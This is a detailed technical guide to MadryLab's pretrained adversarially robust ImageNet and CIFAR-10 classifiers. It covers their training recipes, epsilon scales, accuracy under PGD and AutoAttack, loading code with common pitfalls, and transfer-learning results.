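# The MadryLab pretrained robust models for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

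## What the models are and how they were trained

The MadryLab pretrained robust models are image classifiers trained to stay accurate when someone makes small changes to an image to fool them. They came out in two batches. In 2019, students of Aleksander Mądry at MIT published a handful (the *library models*) with *robustness*, MadryLab's Python package for training and probing neural networks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) released a much larger set (the *transfer models*) with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a collaboration between Microsoft Research and MIT. They built this set to test whether robust networks make better starting points for other vision tasks.

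Both batches consist of checkpoints, which are files that hold a trained network's weights. The library models cover CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs that these networks take in at 224 by 224 pixels. The transfer models cover only ImageNet. Three combinations of architecture and robustness setting occur in both batches, but the two teams used different training procedures, so "the MadryLab robust ResNet-50" can refer to more than one file.

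### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Changes too small to see can easily fool an ordinary image classifier. Microsoft's blog post about the 2020 release, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, shows a photograph of a pig that a pretrained ImageNet classifier labels "airliner" with very high confidence after such a change. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. The alteration looks like faint noise, but an attacker typically computes it from the network's gradients, so that each pixel moves in the direction that makes the classification worse.

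Ordinary training never confronts the network with such images. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) over images $x$ with correct labels $y$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

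Here $\delta$ is a perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values, and epsilon ($\varepsilon$) is the largest size it may have. For each training image, an imagined attacker picks the perturbation within that limit that increases the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. When epsilon is zero, the attacker can't change the image, and the formula reduces to ordinary training. A network trained that way is called a *standard model*, and one trained with a positive epsilon is called a *robust model*.

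Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a bad perturbation in a few small moves. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used it to train their robust ImageNet network. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random perturbation to each, within the allowed size.
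2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Rescale that gradient to a standard length and move the image a set distance along it, so that the loss goes up.
3. If the total perturbation is now larger than epsilon, pull it back to the edge of the allowed region. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the move and the projection a few times (seven in 2019, three in 2020).
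5. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, still with their original correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

The unmodified images take no direct part in the weight update.

The last step treats the worst perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. The motivation is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the inner function at the point where the maximum occurs. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem as they state it requires convexity, which neural networks lack. A few steps of PGD also won't find the exact maximum. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it justifies it, and the main reason to use adversarial training is that the resulting networks remain accurate under attack.

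Engstrom and colleagues describe a random starting perturbation, but the random start is off by default in MadryLab's `robustness.defaults` module, so anyone repeating the 2019 training with the package would have to turn it on. The package also keeps the most damaging perturbation it finds, whereas a literal implementation of PGD would keep the last one. Neither difference is likely to matter much over seven steps, but either could slightly change a replication's results.

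### How large epsilon is

To interpret an epsilon, you need to know how the perturbation is measured and what range the pixel values have. For these models, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a step of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue).

The two measures are Linf and L2. Linf is the largest change to any single value. With a Linf epsilon of 4/255, the attacker can change every value in the image at once, each by up to four brightness levels. For Linf, the projection clips each change to that limit.

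The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the perturbation is longer than epsilon, PGD projects it by scaling it down to length epsilon. An L2 epsilon is harder to picture because the change it allows per value depends on how many values the image has. If all $d$ values change by the same amount $c$, the L2 length is $c\sqrt{d}$. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so an epsilon of 3 spread evenly changes each value by 3/388, or about 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55.4, so an epsilon of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by about 2.3/255.

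An epsilon of 3 on ImageNet and one of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 are about equally severe per input value. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, started from 0.5, by then a fairly standard choice for CIFAR-10, and scaled it roughly with the square root of the number of input values for their other datasets. ImageNet inputs are seven times as wide and high as CIFAR-10's, so strict scaling would give 3.5. They used 3.5 for a nine-class version of ImageNet and rounded down to 3 for the full one. They lacked the computing power to search for the best value, but found that the exact value mattered little for their purpose, generating images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results.

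An L2 perturbation doesn't have to be spread evenly across the image. With an epsilon of 3, an attacker can change nine values from 0 to 1, turning three black pixels white, and leave the rest alone. A Linf limit of 4/255 rules this out, but it allows every value to move by 4/255. That perturbation has an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the limit used to train the L2 model. Neither region contains the other, so an "L2 3" model and a "Linf 4/255" model can't be meaningfully ranked by their epsilons.

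The transfer models were trained with L2 epsilons from 0.01 to 5. Spread evenly across an image, a perturbation of size 5 changes each value by about 3.3 brightness levels, while one of size 0.01 changes each by less than a hundredth of a level. A network trained at 0.01 is therefore called robust but effectively isn't. Whoever tests a model chooses the testing epsilon separately, and it can differ from the training epsilon.

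### The recipes

The table compares the two ImageNet L2 recipes with the one CIFAR-10 recipe that the group specified in its 2019 papers. An epoch is one pass over the training data, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

| Setting | ImageNet, L2 epsilon 3 (Engstrom and colleagues) | ImageNet, all transfer models (Salman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 epsilon 0.5 (Santurkar and colleagues) |
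|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 110 | 90 | 350 |
| Batch size | 256 | 512 | 256 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tenfold learning-rate drops | at epoch 100 | every 30 epochs | at epochs 150 and 250 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Attack steps | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Attack step size | 0.5 | two thirds of epsilon | 0.1 |

At an epsilon of 3, the 2020 attack takes three steps of 2 (two thirds of epsilon). These total 6, the diameter of the allowed region, so the attack could cross the whole region. The 2019 attack takes seven steps of 0.5, which total 3.5. Its search is finer but needs much more compute. Every attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more of each. Each batch therefore took eight forward-and-backward passes in 2019 and four in 2020. Over all epochs, this comes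 to about 880 such passes over ImageNet for the 2019 network and 360 for a 2020 network of the same architecture. Salman and colleagues had dozens of networks to train, so they presumably needed the attack that used less compute.

The 2019 network trained for 100 epochs at the full learning rate of 0.1 and ten at a lower rate, while the 2020 networks spent a third of their training at each of three rates.

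The 2020 ResNet-50 at epsilon 3 was about five percentage points more accurate on unmodified images than its 2019 counterpart. The recipes differ in epochs, batch size, schedule, weight decay and attack, so these two runs can't show which change caused the gain. The longer time at low learning rates may well be the cause, but a weaker training attack could by itself raise accuracy on unmodified images while reducing robustness.

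There is no real doubt that the downloadable transfer models were trained with the recipe described, since Salman and colleagues used one procedure for all of them and released the networks from their experiments. For the 2019 ImageNet L2 model, the evidence is indirect but strong. Engstrom and colleagues report 57.90% accuracy on unmodified images and 35.16% under a 20-step attack, and MadryLab lists the same two figures for the downloadable checkpoint.

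The CIFAR-10 recipe probably describes the released checkpoint, but the evidence is weaker than for ImageNet. Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 epsilon of 0.5, and the library includes a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with the same norm and epsilon, from largely the same people in the same year. They may be the same network, but Santurkar and colleagues give no classification accuracy for theirs, so the two can't be compared by accuracy as the ImageNet networks can. Matching settings don't prove that two networks are the same. The stated recipe for Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet network agrees with that of Engstrom and colleagues in every row of the table, yet a footnote gives its accuracy as only 45%, some thirteen points below that of the released file, so something not reported in either paper must have differed.

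For the remaining library models (the other CIFAR-10 epsilons and everything trained with Linf), MadryLab's list of checkpoints has only the dataset, architecture, norm and training epsilon, plus a general note. According to the note, MadryLab reused the settings of standard training without tuning hyperparameters, and expected that a search would add a few percentage points of robust accuracy. Beating one of these untuned baselines by two points is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

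The sample code on the front page of the documentation, MadryLab's *robustness package*, may mislead readers about how the released checkpoint was trained. It trains a CIFAR network at an L2 epsilon of 0.5 with 20 attack steps of size 1.5, each three times the epsilon. The code demonstrates the interface, and nothing connects it with the released checkpoint. The example in MadryLab's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* is a better guide because its attack settings for the nine-class ImageNet (epsilon 3, seven steps of size 0.5) match those Engstrom and colleagues used.

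### What each set contains

| Set and dataset | Architectures | Norm | Training epsilons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | L2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Library, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Linf | 8/255 |
| Library, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | L2 | 3 |
| Library, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Linf | 4/255, 8/255 |
| Transfer, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2, WRN-50-4 | L2 | six below 1 (0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5), plus 1, 3 and 5 |
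| Transfer, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 | Linf | 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |
| Transfer, ImageNet | DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-50, VGG-16 with batch normalisation, MobileNet-v2, ShuffleNet, MNASNet | L2 | 3 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 with layers twice and four times as wide. The library set has seven robust models and the transfer set has 57. Each set also has standard models for comparison. Salman and colleagues trained ten standard models, one for each architecture. The library's standard ImageNet model is the ResNet-50 that comes with PyTorch, the framework the package is built on.

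The six architectures in the last row are available at only one positive epsilon because they were included for an experiment that held robustness fixed and let accuracy vary. The Linf family has no WRN-50-4. All the robust CIFAR-10 models are ResNet-50s, and every network in both sets is convolutional, so neither set includes a vision transformer. The library also lists no checkpoint for the nine-class ImageNet, although Engstrom and colleagues used networks trained on it for most of the pictures in their main text.

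Salman and colleagues write in the main text that they could use only a coarser grid of epsilons for WRN-50-4, but in the appendix they report its accuracy at all nine positive values. The appendix seems more reliable, because Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a copy of the set on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, includes a WRN-50-4 file for an epsilon of 0.01.

In the file names, the number after "eps" is the epsilon itself for L2 models but is in units of 1/255 for Linf models. A name ending in "linf_eps4.0" therefore refers to a training epsilon of 4/255. Setting an attack's epsilon to 4.0 instead would let the attacker replace the whole image.

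## Choosing a model, loading it and checking its accuracy

A robust checkpoint is more accurate under attack but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, so choosing one mostly means deciding how much ordinary accuracy to give up. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack at a specific testing epsilon, and it is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

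### Accuracy of the library models

MadryLab attacked every library model with 20 and with 100 steps of PGD. The two tables show the 20-step results as percentages. Each row lists a model and its training epsilon, and each column heading is a testing epsilon.

| L2 models | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.25 | 8.66 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
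| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 92.77 | 81.21 | 62.30 | 21.18 | 0.58 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 90.83 | 82.34 | 70.17 | 40.47 | 5.23 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 81.62 | 75.53 | 68.63 | 52.72 | 18.59 | – |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13 | – | 3.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 57.90 | – | 54.42 | 50.67 | 43.04 | 35.16 |

| Linf models | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.25 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
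| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.03 | – | 53.49 | 18.13 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.42 | 33.58 | 13.13 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 47.91 | 33.06 | 19.63 | 5.00 |

You can choose a model by comparing accuracies in the table column for the largest perturbation you expect, then checking how much clean accuracy you would lose with the best one. The best model isn't always the one trained at that epsilon. On CIFAR-10 at a testing epsilon of 0.25, the model trained at 0.5 is 1.1 points more accurate than the one trained at 0.25. That is a small margin between single checkpoints, and a second training run might reverse it.

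How often attacks happen matters too. If an attacker has modified a share $p$ of the images, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy} + p\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, the model trained at 0.25 is 1.9 points more accurate on clean images and 1.1 points less accurate on attacked ones, so it is the better choice unless more than about 63% of the images are attacked.

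By the same calculation, the library's ImageNet model trained at 8/255 compares poorly with the one trained at 4/255. The two are about equally accurate at a testing epsilon of 4/255, but the 8/255 model's clean accuracy is 14.5 points lower. At a testing epsilon of 8/255 it leads by 6.5 points, but its overall accuracy is higher only if attackers have modified more than about 69% of the images.

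### Accuracy of the transfer models

For the transfer models, Salman and colleagues' tables list clean accuracy only. These are the L2 models, by training epsilon:

| L2 epsilon | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
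| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

And these are the Linf models:

| Linf epsilon | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 |
| 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 |
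| 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 |
| 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
| 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 |

The remaining six architectures have one standard and one robust model each:

| | Standard | L2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37 | 66.12 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32 | 65.92 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.66 | 56.78 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26 | 50.05 |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25 | 42.87 |
| MNASNet | 60.97 | 41.03 |

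Robust training reduces accuracy less in larger networks. Training at an L2 epsilon of 3 lowers accuracy by 16.7 points for ResNet-18, 13.0 for ResNet-50, 10.1 for WRN-50-2 and 8.2 for WRN-50-4. Up to an epsilon of about 0.05, any drop is within the noise, and WRN-50-2 scores slightly higher than its standard version.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well a network will work when reused for another task, because some of the less accurate models do better there.

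### Two files with the same description

Three descriptions fit both a library model and a transfer model:

| ResNet-50 for ImageNet | Library, clean | Transfer, clean |
|---|---|---|
| L2, epsilon 3 | 57.90 | 62.83 |
| Linf, epsilon 4/255 | 62.42 | 63.86 |
| Linf, epsilon 8/255 | 47.91 | 54.53 |

A five-point difference in the starting network's accuracy is large enough to affect a comparison, so it helps to find out which file a paper used.

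A paper's citation usually shows whether it used the library's models or the transfer models. MadryLab asks users to cite the library (*Robustness (Python Library)*, 2019, first author Engstrom), whereas users of the transfer models normally cite Salman and colleagues. Some papers cite both, because people often load the transfer models with the library. File names also help, since the library's ImageNet files have names like `imagenet_l2_3_0.pt` and the transfer files have names like `resnet50_l2_eps3.ckpt`.

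If you have the file, you can measure its clean accuracy. For the L2 pair and the Linf 8/255 pair, 5,000 validation images are enough, since the sampling error is then about 0.7 points. The Linf 4/255 models are only 1.4 points apart, so that pair needs all 50,000. The file may also include its accuracy, because version 1.2 of the library started saving accuracies inside checkpoints, according to Madry Lab's *CHANGELOG*.

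### Why AutoAttack gives lower figures than PGD

In its tests, MadryLab set the PGD step size to 2.5 × epsilon / number of steps. With an epsilon of 3 and 20 steps, each step has length 0.375. For any number of steps, the lengths add up to 2.5 × epsilon, which is more than enough to cross the allowed region.

Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered the robust models' accuracy by about half a point at most, and MadryLab saw no need for more steps. The small drop shows that running PGD longer would find few additional errors. A different attack might still lower accuracy further, because PGD maximizes a single loss function and can fail on images that another attack would cause the model to misclassify.

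AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is a random search that needs no gradients. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images with another group's model. The model classified 58% correctly under ordinary PGD, 54% after the first AutoAttack component and 52% after the second.

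RobustBench is a leaderboard of robust classifiers with a package for downloading them. It lists the library models as `Engstrom2019Robustness` and three of the transfer models under names starting with `Salman2020Do`. The table shows RobustBench's AutoAttack figures next to MadryLab's 100-step PGD figures.

| Model | Test | Clean (RobustBench) | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
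| Library ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 90.83 | 70.11 | 69.24 |
| Library ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, Linf 8/255 | 87.03 | 53.29 | 49.25 |
| Library ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Linf 4/255 | 62.56 | 33.38 | 29.22 |
| Transfer ResNet-18 | ImageNet, Linf 4/255 | 52.92 | – | 25.32 |
| Transfer ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Linf 4/255 | 64.02 | – | 34.96 |
| Transfer WRN-50-2 | ImageNet, Linf 4/255 | 68.46 | – | 38.14 |

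PGD overstated robustness by about four points for the Linf models and by less than one for the L2 model. A new method that reaches 52% under PGD on CIFAR-10 has therefore not beaten the library model's 49.25% under AutoAttack. The clean ImageNet figures differ slightly from those in the earlier tables, probably because RobustBench's ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images. Croce and colleagues warn that package versions can slightly change even clean accuracy.

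AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard classified 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a tailored attack. For the library's CIFAR-10 model, the leaderboard shows no accuracy lower than the AutoAttack result.

The two ResNet-50s at Linf 4/255 also help explain the accuracy gap between the sets. The transfer model is 1.5 points better on clean images and 5.7 points better under AutoAttack, although its training attack took fewer steps. For this pair, at least, higher clean accuracy didn't come with lower robustness. RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so the same check isn't available for the better-known epsilon-3 pair.

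### How they compare with newer models

Both sets are now well behind the best robust classifiers. The library model ranks 75th of 99 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard. The top entry, a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. In the lists that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench package, the best CIFAR-10 L2 model reaches 84.97%, compared with 69.24% for the library's. The best ImageNet model, a vision transformer, reaches 59.68%. The transfer WRN-50-2 ranks 24th of 30 on ImageNet, and the library ResNet-50 ranks 27th.

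Network size explains only part of this. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50% accuracy under the Linf attack, nine points more than the library's 50-layer network. On ImageNet, architecture may matter more, since a WRN-50-2 from 2024 reaches 40.60%, only 2.5 points above the transfer model with the same architecture.

These standings may be missing recent work. The newest entries date from 2024, and the RobustBench code had last changed in March 2025 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it that August.

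A high rank also doesn't mean a model will handle other kinds of image damage well. Croce and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, and the library's Linf model classified 38.8% correctly, compared with 74.4% for a standard network. They add that adversarial training does help on average across the CIFAR-10 corruptions. On the ImageNet corruption benchmark, the transfer WRN-50-2 scored 36.09% and a standard ResNet-50 scored 39.48%, though the standard network is narrower.

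### Where the files are

The easiest source for the transfer models is Hugging Face. Hadi Salman, the first author of the 2020 paper, uploaded them there on 7 July 2023, and Madry Lab distributes them under the MIT licence. The copy is probably complete, since the uploads that day contained up to 71 files and the set has 67 networks. Microsoft's blog post still links to the original source, Microsoft's GitHub repository, but that link may be dead. BenjoCowley reported that it no longer worked in a Hugging Face thread titled *Link to code is broken*, which shows no reply.

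The library models are at greater risk of becoming unavailable. Their links are in the README of the library's GitHub repository, and the ImageNet ones lead to Dropbox. Madry Lab's only model repository on Hugging Face holds the transfer set, so there is no official second copy of the library models there. RobustBench also provides three of the seven robust library models, the ones in the AutoAttack table. For the other four, including the ImageNet L2 model, it is safer to download the file before planning work around it, and to keep a copy.

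Each ResNet-50 file in the transfer set should be about 205 MB, the size given in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet50_l2_eps5.ckpt*. The network has 25.6 million weights of four bytes each, or 102 MB, so the file is twice as large as classification requires. The other half is almost certainly the optimiser's state, since training with momentum keeps one extra number per weight. Madry Lab's *robustness.train module* has a function that restores the optimiser from a checkpoint, and the ResNet-18 file is also twice the size of its weights (93.6 MB for 11.7 million weights). Anyone who doesn't intend to resume training can discard the optimiser's state.

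### Loading and checking one model

The example below uses the transfer ResNet-50 with an L2 epsilon of 3. It needs an Nvidia GPU because the package requires a CUDA build of PyTorch. It also needs a local copy of ImageNet, which you have to obtain yourself because of its licence.

1. Download `resnet50_l2_eps3.ckpt` and compare its SHA256 checksum with the one on the file's Hugging Face page.
2. Install the package with `pip install robustness`.
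3. Load the network and measure its clean accuracy:

```
import torch
from robustness.datasets import ImageNet
from robustness.model_utils import make_and_restore_model

data = ImageNet('/data/imagenet')
net, ckpt = make_and_restore_model(
    arch='resnet50', dataset=data,
    resume_path='resnet50_l2_eps3.ckpt')
net.eval()

_, val = data.make_loaders(workers=8, batch_size=100)
right = total = 0
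with torch.no_grad():
    for x, y in val:
        logits = net(x.cuda(), with_image=False)
        right += (logits.argmax(1).cpu() == y).sum().item()
        total += len(y)
print(100 * right / total)    # expect about 62.8
```

4. Attack a batch, outside the `no_grad` block because the attack needs gradients:

```
eps, steps = 3.0, 20
logits, x_adv = net(x.cuda(), y.cuda(), make_adv=True,
                    constraint='2', eps=eps,
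                    step_size=2.5 * eps / steps, iterations=steps)
```

A library checkpoint is a good first test of the attack, since those checkpoints have published PGD figures. The library's own L2 model should score about 35.2% over the whole validation set with these settings.

The package can also run both tests from the command line. The example in MadryLab's walkthrough tests a CIFAR-10 model at an epsilon of 0.5 with 100 steps of size 0.1. The formula behind the published tables gives a step size of 0.0125, so the example may not reproduce those tables exactly.

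`net` is a wrapper around the classifier. According to Madry Lab's *robustness.attacker module*, the wrapper adds the attacks and by default returns both the class scores and the image. Setting `with_image=False` makes it return only the scores, as AutoAttack and most other tools expect. Setting `with_latent=True` adds the representation (the activations just before the output layer) to the output.

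The wrapper also normalises images by subtracting the dataset's mean from the pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation, so it needs images with values between 0 and 1. Most PyTorch pipelines already normalise images. If yours does, the wrapper will normalise them a second time, which lowers accuracy without causing an error. Accuracy also drops without an error if you take the bare classifier (`net.model`) out of the wrapper and give it images that haven't been normalised.

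Normalisation can also make a model look more robust than it is. The standard deviations for ImageNet are around 0.225, so an attack with an epsilon of 3 on already normalised images changes the original pixels by only about 0.68 in L2 length. Based on the first table, the library's L2 model would score about 53% under this attack instead of 35%. Unexpectedly high robust accuracy is therefore a reason to check the units of epsilon.

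Forgetting to call `net.eval()` is another mistake that raises no error. The network then normalises its activations with statistics from the current batch, so accuracy changes with the batch size. Each forward pass also changes the stored statistics, and you have to reload the file to restore them.

Other mistakes at least produce an error:

| What you see | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
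| `invalid load key, 'v'` | You cloned the Hugging Face repository without Git LFS and have a text pointer of about 134 bytes instead of the weights | Download the file itself |
| `unexpected keyword argument 'state_dict_path'` | You copied the README's loading example | Delete that argument |
| A complaint about a tuple | The wrapper returned scores and image together | Set `with_image=False` |
| Input and weights on different devices | The images are still in main memory | Call `.cuda()` on them |
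| A long list of missing and unexpected keys | You loaded the file into a plain PyTorch ResNet | Remove the prefix from the keys |
| `Weights only load failed` | You called `torch.load` directly in PyTorch 2.6 or later | Set `weights_only=False` for a file you trust |

The README's example has two more faults, a missing comma and an undefined variable, so Madry Lab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* is a better page to copy from. The code on that page leaves the images in main memory. This worked when the package automatically wrapped loaded models in DataParallel, PyTorch's tool for spreading work over several GPUs, because DataParallel moves the images to the GPUs. Version 1.2 turned off the wrapping by default, as Madry Lab notes, so the device error may appear.

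DataParallel also adds `module.` to the name of every weight, and the library's wrapper adds `model.`, so the first layer appears as `module.model.conv1.weight`. The package removes this prefix when it loads a file, but if you load the file without the package, you need to remove it yourself. Setting `strict=False` instead silences the error, but PyTorch then skips every weight whose name doesn't match and leaves the network with random weights and an accuracy of about 0.1% on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, renaming isn't enough, because the package's ResNet-50 for small images has a different first layer from PyTorch's.

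The last row of the table concerns the file format. MadryLab saved the library checkpoints with PyTorch 1.1.0 and version 0.2.9 of dill, an extension of pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Opening a pickled file can run any code hidden in it, so since version 2.6 (January 2025) PyTorch has loaded only plain weights by default. It keeps the old behaviour when the caller specifies dill, as the package does, so the change should affect only people who call `torch.load` themselves. They should also pass `pickle_module=dill`. If an error message mentions dill, the first thing to try is installing dill 0.2.9 in a separate environment.

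You can avoid most of this for the models on RobustBench. The function `load_model` takes a model name such as `Salman2020Do_R50`, the dataset and the norm, then downloads the file and returns a network ready for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues recommend installing the package from GitHub, because automatic downloads may fail in the stable release.

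## Using a robust model as the starting point for another vision task

People who have only a few thousand labelled images usually adapt a vision network already trained on ImageNet, called a *backbone*, rather than train one from scratch. Salman and colleagues judged backbones by their clean accuracy on the new task after adaptation. Keeping the adapted network robust to attack is a separate aim, and a recipe that improves clean accuracy can fail at it completely.

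### The two procedures

In *fixed-feature transfer*, you freeze the backbone's weights, remove its output layer and train a new one on the representation. With a ResNet-50 and ten classes, you train only about 20,000 weights. In *full-network transfer*, you start from the same pretrained weights but train all of them, which takes more compute and usually gives higher accuracy.

Salman and colleagues trained both for 150 epochs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate that started at 0.01 or 0.001 and dropped tenfold every 50 epochs. They enlarged small images to ImageNet size. The batch-normalisation statistics in their frozen backbones kept adapting to the new images. If you instead compute all the representations once with `net.eval()`, which fixes those statistics, and fit a classifier to them, you may get different numbers.

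### Accuracy on twelve datasets

The study covered twelve image-classification datasets and four architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4), each with a standard model and the L2 models. For each dataset, the team picked the best architecture and epsilon using one set of random seeds, then measured accuracy over ten trials with other seeds. Using separate seeds prevents the robust models from scoring higher merely because there were more of them to choose from. The table gives the accuracy of the best robust model and the best standard model, in per cent.

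| Dataset | Frozen, robust | Frozen, standard | Full, robust | Full, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 81.29 | 98.70 | 97.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16 | 60.08 | 89.22 | 86.20 |
| Cars | 51.35 | 44.54 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 44.24 | 38.52 | 86.26 | 86.19 |
| Food | 69.32 | 65.73 | 89.10 | 88.61 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.80 | 56.02 | 64.97 | 63.90 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 92.54 | 90.01 | 95.67 | 94.85 |
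| Birdsnap (bird species) | 50.75 | 48.40 | 76.41 | 75.90 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 85.16 | 82.87 | 87.92 | 86.54 |
| Flowers | 92.05 | 91.83 | 96.94 | 97.13 |
| Pets | 92.08 | 91.92 | 94.36 | 94.43 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.38 | 70.32 | 77.05 | 76.11 |

With frozen features, the robust backbone is much more accurate than the standard one on the two CIFAR datasets, moderately more accurate on most others, and about equal on flowers, pets and textures. Full fine-tuning shrinks the gaps to three points or less and eliminates them on Cars and Aircraft. On some datasets, the choice between freezing and fine-tuning matters far more than the choice of backbone. On Cars, for example, fine-tuning improves both kinds of model by 40 points.

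The detailed results give a reason to be cautious about the moderate gains, because many of them come from WRN-50-4, and the standard version of that network has odd results. With frozen features, it reaches 79.81% on CIFAR-10, while the same architecture trained at an epsilon of 0.01 reaches 89.90%. The second network is more accurate on eleven of the twelve datasets, although the two are equally accurate on ImageNet. In the other three architectures, an epsilon of 0.01 changes accuracy by at most about 2.5 points in either direction. A perturbation that small can hardly explain a ten-point gain, so the cause is probably something else about the standard WRN-50-4. The ten trials can't rule this out, because they repeat only the transfer step, not the ImageNet training.

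Without WRN-50-4, the robust models' frozen-feature lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.2 on Food and from 2.3 to 0.6 on Caltech-256. On SUN397, the best standard network is slightly ahead. The CIFAR leads barely change, at 14 and 20 points. The evidence that robust features help is therefore very strong for CIFAR but fairly weak for several of the other datasets.

Salman and colleagues report that robust models keep improving as they get wider, while standard models level off or get worse. The claim about robust models holds up well on Birdsnap. With the pretrained layers frozen, accuracy at an epsilon of 3 rises from 37.10% for ResNet-50 to 38.23% at twice the width and 39.91% at four times the width. Accuracy for the standard models falls from 48.35% to 47.54% and 45.45%, but the nearly standard WRN-50-4 (epsilon 0.01) reaches 50.72%. The decline at four times the width may therefore be specific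 to the standard WRN-50-4 checkpoint rather than a result of standard training in general.

ImageNet accuracy still matters among equally robust backbones. Across the six other architectures at an epsilon of 3, it predicts CIFAR-10 accuracy after full fine-tuning almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.97). But an epsilon of 3 doesn't suit every task. The robust DenseNet-161 is more accurate than the standard version on CIFAR-10 (98.67% vs. 97.84%) but less accurate on Pets (91.85% vs. 94.55%).

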